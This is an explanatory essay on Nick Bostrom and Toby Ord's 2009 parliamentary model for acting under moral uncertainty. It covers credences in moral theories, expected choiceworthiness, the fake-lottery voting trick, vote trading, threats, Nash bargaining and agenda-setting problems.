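# Nick Bostrom's 2009 moral parliament proposal for acting under moral uncertainty

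## The problem of moral uncertainty and the post of January 2009

In *Moral uncertainty*, a post of 1 January on the blog Overcoming Bias, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a way to act when you do not know which moral theory is correct. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how probable you think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what they decide. Bostrom had worked on the idea with a colleague, Toby Ord, and called it the parliamentary model.

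Most uncertainty concerns facts. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Alice packs bulky waterproofs for the day and it stays dry. She didn't need them, but if rain was likely and she dislikes getting wet, she chose sensibly. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, however, may know everything about how the animal lived and died and still not know whether eating it is wrong. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which basic moral theory is correct.

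The parallel with Alice suggests that a morally uncertain person can also choose sensibly or foolishly, whatever the moral truth is. Some philosophers deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman hold that what you ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on your beliefs about them. Weatherson thinks that a person who wants to do the right thing, whatever that is, makes a fetish of rightness and neglects the things that matter. Harman objects that if your moral beliefs determined what you ought to do, ignorance of morality would be an excuse. The usual answer, which Bostrom's proposal takes for granted, is that people have to make decisions without knowing the true principles.

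### Probabilities for moral theories

To allot seats in the parliament, you need a credence in each moral theory. Your credence in a theory is the probability, from 0 to 1, that you give to its being correct. You might have a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, and 0.4 in a theory that prohibits killing an innocent person whatever the benefit.

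Several readers of Overcoming Bias doubted that probabilities for moral claims mean anything. *Does the Modesty Argument Apply to Moral Claims?*, an earlier post on the blog, had argued this at length. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.35 to the claim that it is wrong to lie to a murderer at the door. That cannot mean that 35 out of 100 identical lies would be wrong, because if one is wrong they all are. Nor does anyone have a rule for converting the strength of a philosophical objection into a number. The post also argued that the numbers would give absurd guidance. Two legislators who both assign 0.5 to the central question about abortion could hardly vote to legalise half of all abortions, or have each woman toss a coin.

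A commenter under that post argued that no observation could raise or lower a moral credence, because what we perceive depends on physics, and physics is the same whether killing is good or bad. The complaint came up again in 2009, when one commenter on Bostrom's post could not see how the starting probabilities would ever change, and asked why anyone should call them probabilities when they were only a set of numbers adding up to one. Another asked what it meant for a moral system to be "correct".

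These objections are not equally strong. The argument about the hundred lies would rule out too much, since a mathematician can reasonably think an unproved conjecture is likely to be true, even though it is either true every time or false every time. The abortion case rests on a mistake about what probabilities are for. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of rain must still either pack a raincoat or leave it at home. She needs a rule for combining the probability with what is at stake, and Bostrom was looking for such a rule. The point about evidence is harder to answer. People do revise their moral views in response to arguments and intuitions, but they cannot afterwards check whether the revised view is correct, as they can check a forecast against the weather.

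The parliament requires mutually exclusive moral theories and a person who can judge, at least roughly, how plausible she finds each one. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, write credences as numbers but hold that the exact values do not matter and that imprecise ones would work as well. The parliament does not require an account of how credences should change, since it uses the ones she has when she decides. But the weights must express how likely she thinks each theory is to be true, because if they expressed nothing, she would have no reason to obey delegates seated according to them.

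### Two simpler rules

The orthodox rule for acting under factual uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. You assign each possible outcome of an act a number, its utility, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure scores 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, drugs B and C each have an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and drug A has one of 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she is certain that it is not the best drug.

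Maximising expected choiceworthiness carries this over to moral theories. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to some theory. If your credences in the theories are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the theories give option A the scores C₁(A), C₂(A) and so on, its expected choiceworthiness is

p₁C₁(A) + p₂C₂(A) + …

and you take the option with the highest total. Like Jill's calculation, this allows a grave risk to outweigh a slightly more probable small gain.

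The scores are hard to add because they come from different theories. Suppose you can kill one innocent person to save five, and you divide your credence between utilitarianism and an absolute prohibition on killing. To add the scores, you must know whether four extra deaths under utilitarianism are worse than one killing under the prohibition. This is an intertheoretic comparison, a judgement that a difference in value on one moral theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another, and philosophers have no agreed way of making one.

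Where comparisons are possible, the rule can let a theory you hardly believe determine what you should do, a problem known in the literature as fanaticism. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even an insect and even unintentionally, is as bad as killing a human being. Suppose a driver gives this theory a credence of one in a thousand, and her car will kill ten thousand insects over the years. Under the rule, she must count the driving as equivalent to ten human deaths, which outweighs most of her other moral concerns.

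Under the rule known as "my favourite theory", you follow only the theory in which you have the highest credence. The rule is easy to apply and requires no comparisons between theories. Bostrom thought it led to "dangerous and unstable extremism", and the case against it has grown since. It takes no account of stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that if you have 51% credence in a theory on which one option is slightly better, and 49% in a theory on which that same option is enormously worse, you must still choose it under this rule.

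The answer also depends on how you count theories. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, the view that you ought to pursue your own interest. She finds ten varieties of utilitarianism equally plausible, so if each counts as a separate theory with 9% credence, egoism becomes her favourite. The rule can then require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong.

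Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to repair this by counting two views as one theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues reply that almost everyone will then have only a tiny credence in their favourite theory. They describe a woman who is nearly certain of prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but who is unsure how much more. Her credence is split among 98 versions of prioritarianism at 1% each, so she has to follow utilitarianism, in which her credence is 2%. Gustafsson has since given up the favourite-theory rule for a different reason. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that it sometimes prescribes a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite series, on every theory in which you have any credence.

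### Five units of total happiness against two of average

Bostrom illustrated the difficulty of comparing moral theories with two very similar ones. Under total utilitarianism you should maximise the sum of happiness, and under average utilitarianism the happiness per person. Suppose you have X% credence in the total view and the rest in the average view, and an action would add 5 units to total happiness but lower the average by 2. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than everyone else, can do this. If four people have 15 units each and a fifth arrives with 5, the total rises from 60 to 65 and the average falls from 15 to 13. Bostrom asked for which values of X you should take such an action.

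The tempting calculation is 5 × X% − 2 × (100 − X)%, which is positive once X is above about 29. But it treats one unit of average happiness as worth exactly one unit of total happiness, and nothing in either theory makes that so. Let one unit of the average count for k units of the total. Acting then has the higher expected choiceworthiness when 5X > 2k(100 − X), or

X > 200k / (5 + 2k).

| Exchange rate k | Credence in the total view above which you should act |
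|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 98% |

The cases in which the two theories agree don't settle the value of k. The theories always agree when the number of people is fixed, and among four people, raising the average by one unit raises the total by four. That suggests k = 4 and a threshold of 62%. But there are five people after the birth, so k = 5 is equally well supported, and it gives a threshold of 67%. A person whose credence in the total view is 65% falls between the two thresholds and still has no answer.

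Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, explain why the gap exists. If a theory consists only of a ranking of outcomes and the ratios between differences in value, multiplying all its numbers by a million doesn't change the theory. They compare a population of 4 with an average well-being of 50 to a population of 16 with an average of 25. With equal credence in the average view and the total view, the sum is ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200), which favours the larger population. If the average view's numbers are multiplied by a million and the total view's are left as they are, the sum favours the smaller population.

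Some philosophers conclude that comparisons between theories do not exist. Greaves and Ord reject that conclusion and review several ways of fixing a common scale, which would make it possible to calculate expected value across theories. Their main result is that, in a range of cases, as the number of lives at stake grows, the option with the higher expected value becomes the one favoured by the total view or a close relative of it, however low your credence in that view.

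Bostrom's other reason for doubting the calculation was that many moral theories, unlike total and average utilitarianism, reject maximising. Some contain absolute prohibitions, and others permit you to do less than the best. Bostrom also mentioned contractarian theories, virtue ethics and error theory, which holds that no moral claim is true.

A commenter replied that a utility function can represent any morality that is computable and finitely expressible. The reply has some merit, since utilities need not measure good consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they can reflect such things as who performs the act. Bostrom answered with the example of Kantianism. If an infinitely negative utility represents its prohibition on lying, then a credence of 0.01% in Kantianism outweighs every finite utilitarian consideration, and the utility function may still not capture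 the theory's structure. A finite penalty would avoid that result, but somebody would have to choose its size in units of utilitarian happiness, which raises the exchange-rate problem again. Another commenter accused Bostrom of adding utilities from different functions, each with its own scale and units. That objection applies less to Bostrom than to the weighted sum, which requires such addition.

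### The status of the proposal

Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem of moral uncertainty in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Jansenists held that you must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while some Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers then largely neglected the subject until the end of the twentieth century, and the modern literature was still small when Bostrom wrote.

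Newberry and Ord date Bostrom's idea to 2006. The 2009 post reported progress on a paper that Bostrom and Ord were writing. They had arguments against some solutions and "tricks that work for a few special cases", but for other cases they had only what Bostrom called "a kind of metaphor". They did not think the metaphor was exactly correct, and it was "a bit under-determined". The post ended by asking readers for improvements, and drew 71 comments. In one comment, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom conceded that the proposal was "far from a complete formal model".

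Bostrom and Ord also meant the parliament for limited use. Replying the following year to a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Ord wrote that they preferred to treat moral and factual uncertainty in exactly the same way wherever they could. They turned to bargaining when the calculation was ill-defined, as when one asks how much happiness, for a utilitarian, is worth a broken promise for a Kantian. Even then, Ord did not expect bargaining to yield a "unique canonical answer", only to get the hard cases mostly right when the alternative was to say nothing about them.

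Other people worked on making the model precise, including the LessWrong users who joined the *Polymath-style attack* in 2014. Neither Bostrom nor Ord published a formal statement of the model until 2021, when Ord and Toby Newberry released one as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

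## How the parliament decides: seats, bargaining and the fake lottery

The parliament works in four steps: allotting seats, bargaining, voting and acting on the result. In a parliament of a hundred seats, a theory with 40% credence gets forty delegates. Credences that include fractions of a percent need a larger parliament. Newberry and Ord point out that if the credences are rational numbers, there is always a parliament size that gives every theory a whole number of delegates.

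A reader of Bostrom's post asked whether each variety of utilitarianism should count as a separate theory. A follow-up comment, apparently from the same reader, withdrew the question because a theory's number of seats depends only on its probability. The person whose favourite theory became egoism when she counted ten varieties of utilitarianism separately would seat 10 egoists and 90 utilitarians, 9 for each variety. Splitting utilitarianism this way doesn't change the parliament's decision as long as the ten varieties agree about the choice being made.

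Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive a matching result for a more exact model of bargaining. They use the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from game theory that selects the outcome with the largest product of the bargainers' gains. They measure each gain from the disagreement point, which is what each bargainer gets if they reach no agreement, and raise it to the power of the theory's credence. If utilitarianism has credence 0.9 and gains g, it contributes g^0.9 to the product. If it is split into ten identical copies with credence 0.09 each, every copy contributes g^0.09, and together they still contribute g^0.9.

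Real varieties of utilitarianism differ from one another. If each of the ten favours a slightly different option, their 90 delegates may cast 9 votes for each, which gives the option backed by the 10 egoists the most votes. A theory divided into varieties keeps the same total number of seats but can split its votes, and the most serious objection to Bostrom and Ord's voting rule is based on this problem.

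### Trading votes

Majority voting takes no account of how much voters care. Jones (2024) observes in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* that three voters who hardly mind can outvote two who care deeply. If a committee has several issues to settle, its members can get round this by trading votes on issues they think unimportant for votes on issues they think important. Bostrom's delegates do the same, so those representing a theory with few seats can get their way on the issues they consider vital if they give up influence on other issues.

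Bostrom gave the example of a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism. He expected this person's parliament to serve the person's own satisfaction most of the time, but to make concessions where utilitarians think a great deal is at stake. The person might give part of their income to research on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, "and otherwise live completely selfishly".

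The delegates need more than a ranking of the options to reach that bargain. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* includes an example in which the egoists' ranking is exactly the reverse of the utilitarians'. The two rankings alone don't explain why the person should donate 40% of her income and behave selfishly rather than donate nothing and help old ladies across the road. The first bargain makes sense only because the utilitarians care far more about the donation than about the old ladies. So each delegate must be able to say how much more one thing matters to her than another. She doesn't have to compare her scale with another delegate's, so bargaining avoids the intertheoretic comparisons that the weighted sum requires.

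However, a series of vote trades can leave every member worse off. Economists found such cases soon after others had hoped that trading would make committees respond to how strongly their members feel. Jones models a committee voting on two issues, where two members who don't know each other's preferences may swap votes. In most of the situations Jones considers, the swap lowers the committee's total utility because it overrides a majority that was serving the group reasonably well.

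That total has no counterpart in the moral parliament, because adding up different theories' gains requires a common scale. The older finding still applies, because judging that everyone is worse off doesn't require comparing theories. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates and each pair strikes a private deal. Each theory gains from its own two deals and loses from the deal between the other two, and the loss may be larger than the gains. Requiring every theory's consent to each deal would prevent this, but Bostrom set no such condition.

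### Why the delegates believe in a lottery

Under majority rule, giving theories seats in proportion to credence doesn't give them proportional power. In Bostrom's example the utilitarians have 10 votes out of 100, so the egoists win every vote without them and have no reason to concede anything. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, note that even a faction with 49% of the votes may be unable to influence any decision.

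Bostrom and Ord's remedy was fake randomisation, which the post called "an extra trick". The delegates bargain and vote believing that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but you always take the option with the most votes. Bostrom postulated this as one of several ways the imaginary parliament should differ from real ones. Newberry and Ord kept it in 2021 as a variant of what they call "proportional chances voting".

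In an invented example, theory P has 60 seats and theory Q has 40, and their delegates disagree on two issues. P's delegates value winning the first issue at 10 and the second at 1. Q's delegates value them the other way round.

| | P's delegates | Q's delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Known majority rule | 11 | 0 |
| Belief in the lottery, no trade | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| P takes issue 1, Q takes issue 2 | 10 | 10 |

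If everyone knows that the majority wins, P's delegates win both issues, get 11, and have no reason to trade. If they believe a lottery will decide each vote, they expect a 60% chance of winning each issue, worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.6. Q's delegates expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.4. Both sides would prefer 10, so they agree that all hundred delegates will vote P's way on the first issue and Q's way on the second. Because both votes are unanimous, a real lottery would have produced the same result as the majority rule.

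The false belief gives delegates a reason to bargain for every vote. Under majority rule an extra vote matters only if it tips the balance, so delegates have no reason to bargain for most votes. Delegates who believe in the lottery think that every vote, whoever casts it, moves the odds by one percentage point. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack* concluded that each delegate would then trade away her votes on every issue except the one she cares about most, and that the outcome on any issue would depend on how many delegates put it first. The same contributor expected delegates to exaggerate their preferences to get better terms. Another replied that since the delegates are imaginary, you can stipulate that everyone sees their true preferences.

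If the values of different issues add up, you can also work out how large a concession the egoists in Bostrom's example would make. With 90% of the seats, they expect 90% of everything they have at stake, so they will agree to the donation in exchange for deciding everything else if it costs them less than the remaining 10%. The utilitarians will accept if the donation is worth more than 10% of what they have at stake. Bostrom's guess that the person would give away some of her income, but not most of it, fits these limits. The exact amount within them depends on how the delegates bargain.

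Heitzig and Simmons provide some evidence that believing in a lottery does lead voters to compromise. They consider three factions, each with a favourite option that the other two dislike, and a fourth option that everyone likes almost as much as their own favourite. If one faction has a majority and the voters act strategically, the usual voting methods either elect that faction's favourite or choose among the three favourites by a proportional draw. They describe two methods that use chance and make the compromise certain to win, and argue that no method without chance can protect a minority in this way. Bostrom and Ord's rule uses no chance, and it seems to escape this argument only because the voters wrongly believe it is a lottery.

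Sometimes the delegates have no trade to agree on. Suppose that P's and Q's delegates both value the first issue at 10 and the second at 1, so that no trade can benefit both. Q's delegates still expect 4.4, but they get nothing, because P's side has more votes on each issue and wins both. A contributor to the 2014 discussion noticed that a minority in this position would never get its way and would never know it. Fake randomisation limits the majority's power only where the minority has something to offer in a trade.

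Such failures may be common. Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, and the most likely option had an average chance of being chosen of about 65% under one of their methods and 53% under the other. But their voters made one decision at a time, and delegates who can trade across issues should agree more often.

### How a theory with 12 seats can win

A commenter on Bostrom's post, whom the 2014 discussion names as Harras, objected that the delegates' false belief in the lottery creates a new problem. Suppose most theories consider it very important to avoid option X, but each prefers a different alternative. Delegates who believe in the lottery see no point in concentrating their votes on one alternative, so X may get the most votes.

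Suppose eight theories have 11 seats each. Each theory's delegates rate their own favourite option at 100, the other seven favourites at 99 and option X at 0. A ninth theory has 12 seats, and its delegates want X. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, X wins with 12 votes to 11 for each of the others, although you have 88% credence in theories that rate X as the worst option.

Two delegates could prevent this by switching to another theory's favourite, which would then have 13 votes. But they don't know that coming first matters. Voting for their own favourite, the delegates of one of the eight theories expect

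0.11 × 100 + 0.77 × 99 + 0.12 × 0 = 87.23.

If they move all 11 votes to another theory's favourite, they expect 0.88 × 99 = 87.12. They believe X has a 12% chance whatever they do, so switching only lowers the chance of the option they like best. Taking turns wouldn't give them a reason to switch either, because if all eight theories united behind each theory's favourite in turn over eight similar decisions, each would still expect an average of 87.23.

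Newberry and Ord's own example has the same weakness as the case of eight theories that almost agree, which may look contrived. Kira is choosing between pork pie, which she would enjoy most, linguine with clams, and lentil curry, which she would enjoy least. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count pigs but not clams, 10 who count all animals, and 20 who hold that eating pork is always wrong. Newberry and Ord think the delegates would most plausibly settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

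But the curry is the worst of the three dishes for the 40 human-welfare delegates, so they vote for the pie unless someone offers them a concession on another decision. If they vote for the pie and the 20 opponents of pork choose the curry, the votes are 40 for the pie, 30 for the linguine and 30 for the curry. The pie wins, and Kira eats pork despite her 60% credence that this is wrong. Her other delegates won't unite to stop it, because they believe the pie would have the same 40% chance however they split their votes between the linguine and the curry.

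### Replies to the objection

One commenter had assumed that the delegates would vote on whole policies, including policies that leave the choice to chance. The eight theories could then support an equal mixture of their favourites. The mixture is worth (100 + 7 × 99) / 8 = 99.125 to each of them, and with 88 votes it would easily beat X. But the delegates think it has only an 88% chance of winning, so they value voting for it at 0.88 × 99.125 = 87.23, the same as voting separately. They can coordinate, but they gain nothing by it. You could require delegates to join the larger group whenever they are indifferent, but that adds a rule, and it would fail if coordinating took even slight effort, because the delegates would no longer be indifferent.

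Other replies change the voting method. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, X loses to each of the eight favourites by 88 votes to 12. The result may then depend on which pairs come up and in what order, so somebody has to set the agenda.

Approval voting, in which delegates may support as many options as they like, also defeats X. Suppose the delegates believe that an option's chance equals its share of all approvals. Each of the eight theories then does best by approving all eight favourites, which reduces X's share to 12 approvals out of 716, or 1.7%. But the ninth theory loses bargaining power, because its 12 seats no longer carry a believed 12% chance that its delegates can trade. Under approval voting, a theory's power grows with the number of options its delegates can accept, so it is no longer proportional to your credence.

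A third suggestion was to eliminate the least popular option in successive rounds, with delegates forgetting each round and treating the next as the only vote on the issue. This works in the case above because supporters of each eliminated favourite move to the remaining ones, and X never gets more than 12 votes. However, it requires delegates to forget earlier rounds as well as hold a false belief about the voting rule, and the contributor who proposed it suspected that it would have its own disadvantages.

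One of Heitzig and Simmons's methods does better. Each voter states, for every option, how many people may withhold their approval before she withholds hers. The method determines who approves of what, draws one ballot at random, and selects the most widely approved option among those its voter approves of. If the delegates' ratings serve as these limits, all 88 opponents of X approve of all eight favourites, because only 12% of the parliament withholds approval. One of the favourites, chosen by some tie-break, then has an 88% chance and X keeps its 12%. If you take the most likely option instead of drawing a ballot, X loses, and the ninth theory's delegates have kept their bargaining power. Nobody has shown that this combination works in general, and it replaces the simple vote that Bostrom described.

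If the delegates knew the real rule, the eight theories would unite against X at once, but P's delegates would stop bargaining with Q's. The false belief that leads a majority to bargain also keeps smaller groups from realizing that they need to combine. Newberry and Ord remark that members of a real parliament would eventually see through the deception, whereas you can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do. That answers the worry that the delegates might find out, but not Harras's objection, which arises when they remain deceived.

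A real lottery would avoid the problem, but with the drawback of leaving the choice to chance. X would have a 12% chance, and the eight theories would get the 87.23 their delegates expect, instead of the 0 they get under the fake lottery. Bostrom wanted to "avoid paying the cost of the randomization", and the fake lottery does avoid it when bargaining ends in unanimity. When the votes stay scattered, always taking the option with the most votes can turn a small risk of a terrible choice into a certainty.

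## The rules left undefined: threats, agenda and the scale of decisions

Bostrom said he called the model imprecise because voting systems have faults. In his comment under the post, reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he also admitted two gaps in the rules. The delegates should not engage in blackmail, but he and Ord did not "have a full specification of this", and they had no rule for setting the agenda. He still thought people knew enough about real parliaments to make some predictions, for example that a theory with more delegates will usually have more influence. The comment does not mention a third gap, which is how many decisions the parliament should settle at once. This gap has caused at least as much trouble since.

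### Threats

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, thought the main difficulty was setting up delegates who don't bargain quite like real agents. A real agent may try to get concessions from everyone else by threatening to adopt a terrible policy it doesn't want.

Suppose a theory has 10 seats out of 100, and its delegates threaten to vote for an outcome that the other 90 rate at −1000, where the status quo is 0. If everyone knew that the majority wins, the 90 could ignore the threat. But delegates who believe that a lottery weighted by votes will decide give the outcome a 10% chance, so they expect to lose 0.1 × 1000 = 100 and will accept a loss of up to 100 to prevent it. The person who obeys this parliament then makes a real sacrifice to avoid an outcome that could have won only if the other 90 had scattered their votes.

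You could forbid the tactic by requiring delegates to vote for whatever their theory ranks highest, unless they have agreed to do otherwise. The ten delegates could then no longer threaten to vote for the terrible outcome, because they don't want it. But the rule wouldn't help if they represented a theory on which sinners ought to suffer forever. They would then want the outcome, and voting for it because they think it is right would not be a threat. The other delegates would still expect to lose 100 and would concede just as much to avoid it.

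Thomas Cederborg raised this problem about a plan for an AI that would act for all of humanity, with a parliament representing people instead of theories. Cederborg's target was the random-dictator baseline, a lottery in which each party's chance of getting its first choice equals its share of the seats. Bostrom's delegates expect the same lottery if they make no deals. Yudkowsky, who reports the criticism and accepts it, supposes that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1, the others can expect at most

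0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

from the lottery. They would be better off with nothing, so the 1% can demand nearly everything in return for not creating the hell.

Few people give such a moral theory much credence. But the size of the concession depends on the credence multiplied by how bad the outcome is, so even a tiny credence can produce a large concession if the outcome is bad enough. The parliament would then have its own version of fanaticism, even though high stakes don't give a theory more seats.

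### Replacing the delegates with a formula

One contributor to the 2014 discussion suggested removing the delegates' intelligence altogether and specifying an algorithm that is merely inspired by parliaments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did this by dropping the voting and keeping the bargaining. In symbols, their credence-weighted Nash solution selects the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

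(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here uᵢ and dᵢ are the values that theory i gives to the option and to the disagreement point, and pᵢ is your credence in the theory. An option is excluded if any theory values it below the disagreement point. The theories' values don't need a common scale, because multiplying all of one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's product by the same factor.

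Choosing the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, is difficult. When a union bargains with an employer, one can try to predict that outcome. Moral theories do not actually bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no fact about what would happen without an agreement. You have to pick a disagreement point that makes the formula give sensible answers. They suggest the value of the worst available option for each theory, the random dictator, or something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

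An example adapted from *Polymath-style attack* shows how much this choice matters. Two theories have credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and each is scored from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. The available compromises give the theories any pair of values whose squares add up to 1, such as 0.8 and 0.6. The random dictator gives them expected values of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Disagreement point | Exponents | Value for the 90% theory | Value for the 10% theory |
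|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option for each | By credence | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Random dictator | Equal | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Random dictator | By credence | 0.99 | 0.16 |

In the last row credence counts twice, in the lottery and in the exponents, so the less probable theory gets about half as much as in the other rows. The contributor who devised the example gave roughly the last row's figures for the first row's method, and so wrongly concluded that it treated the less probable theory more harshly than the second row's method. Another contributor defended using equal exponents with the random dictator, but then doubted this because letting every delegate bargain separately amounts to weighting by credence.

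The formula does not solve Cederborg's problem either. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, delegates who sincerely want a terrible outcome lower what everyone else can expect without a deal. Using the worst options instead weakens the others' position further. Using doing nothing would protect them but give every theory a veto. If you had 1% credence in a theory that says any change makes things worse, you could never do anything, because every other option would leave that theory below its disagreement value.

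Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in their 2019 draft that bargaining was worse than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the 2024 published version, they left open which was better.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a market as their model instead of a parliament. Each theory's representative owns a share of your money or other resources equal to your credence in that theory. If the representatives reach no agreement, each spends her share as her theory recommends. Credence therefore affects the bargain through ownership, and the gains have equal exponents.

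They describe a donor, Jane, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. Without a deal, the utilitarian representative would fund fertility treatment and the anti-natalist would fund contraception, and the two donations would cancel out. Both representatives see some value in malaria nets. If f, c and m are the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism. Both get 0 without a deal, so the product of their gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets.

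When the thing at stake can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share. They leave open whether you should actually draw lots or, much as Bostrom and Ord proposed, take the option most likely to win. But dividing resources does not remove Cederborg's problem. If a dollar can do 100 times as much harm as good, a representative with 1% of the money can still cancel out the good done with the other 99%.

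### One decision or many

Suppose that only one decision remains. Theory P has 51 seats, and its delegates think option A is slightly better than option B. Theory Q has 49, and its delegates think A is vastly worse. Q's delegates would concede a great deal on other decisions to avoid A, but there are none, so A wins. The contributor who opened the 2014 discussion with this case saw no way to dismiss it as artificial, since someone might face an important decision on their deathbed.

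The parliament can't fix this by considering how strongly each side feels if there are only two options and the delegates' scales can't be compared. Each theory's scale shows only that one option is best and the other worst, so P's slight preference looks the same as Q's horror. Nash's formula has the same limitation. Suppose the disagreement point is the worst option for each theory, and you choose A with probability q. P then gets a fraction q of the most it could gain, and Q gets 1 − q. The product q^0.51 × (1 − q)^0.49 is largest when q = 0.51, so the formula leads to something close to a coin toss, however terrible Q's delegates think A is.

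Another contributor proposed that the delegates should bargain before they know which decision they will face. Suppose that only one of two equally likely decisions will arise. Winning the first is worth 1 to P's delegates and 10 to Q's, and winning the second is worth 10 to P's and 1 to Q's. If they leave the decision to the lottery, P's delegates expect ½ × 0.51 × (1 + 10) ≈ 2.8, and Q's expect 2.7. If they agree that Q will decide the first and P the second, each side expects ½ × 10 = 5. If the first decision then arises, you follow Q, although P has more seats and no other decision will follow.

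This gives the answer most people would want, but it depends on which decisions the delegates imagine and how likely they think each one is. Someone on their deathbed expects no second decision, so they would have to keep a bargain over choices they might have faced, and somebody would have to specify those choices. The contributor also worried about delegates who have little to negotiate with. If a theory's delegates care equally about everything, they have no less important issue to concede.

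A third contributor suggested adding dummy bills, which the delegates would believe were real decisions but nobody would carry out. P's delegates could then give up the real decision in return for winning a dummy one. The contributor called this "quite ugly". It would also let whoever wrote the dummy bills decide which theory gave way. If the dummy bills mattered a lot to Q's delegates and little to P's, Q's delegates might have no reason to trade for the real decision.

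A person who has several decisions to make must still choose whether to take them together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and who also has a million dollars to give either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The donation matters far more than the killing under total utilitarianism, and far less under commonsense morality. The first number in each cell below is the utilitarian value, and the second is the commonsense value.

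| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices separately, each has two options, and the two theories conflict over them with equal credence, so under the formula she tosses a fair coin for each choice. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. There is a one in four chance that she will kill someone and also give the money to the homeless, which has a value of −9 under both theories.

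If Jenny treats the whole situation as one choice among four options, she should let the two die and spend the money on extinction risk. With a disagreement value of −10 for each theory, both theories gain 19 and the weighted product is 19^0.5 × 19^0.5 = 19. Tossing a coin between the theories' favourite combinations would give each an average gain of 10, and a product of 10. Only the way Jenny groups her choices has changed, since her situation and moral beliefs are the same.

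Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled way to group them. On their view, your options are the plans you can decide on now. Almost anyone can decide on one of Jenny's four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice and accept the compromise. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so their view doesn't require it. The reply works for Jenny, but they don't say exactly what makes someone able to decide on a plan. The reply also means that two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead of them may have to act differently because one is better at planning.

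### Setting the agenda

Even if you know which decisions belong together, someone must choose the options for each vote and the order of the votes. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack* sketched this problem using three theories with equal credence.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | A | B | C |
| Theory 2 | B | C | A |
| Theory 3 | C | A | B |

Theories 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. If the parliament first votes on A and B and then puts the winner against C, the result is C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose any of the three outcomes without changing any delegate's preferences.

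The cycle also causes trouble when the votes are about different situations. Suppose you have A and can exchange it for C for a small fee. Two thirds of your parliament approve. Later you can exchange C for B, and then B for A, each for a small fee, and two thirds approve each time. You end up with A again, minus three fees, which is worse according to every theory than refusing all three exchanges. The delegates could have agreed to refuse if they had known what was coming, but each vote offered only two options, so they had nothing to trade.

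In the 2014 discussion, one participant tried to write down a complete agenda, with 100 delegates voting on ten bills in an order that everyone knew in advance. Another replied that a fixed order makes some trades hard to enforce, because a delegate who has received a favour on an early bill may not return it on a later one. Delegates would also bargain over the position of each bill. Voting on all the bills simultaneously would avoid this, as would letting delegates sell their votes outright.

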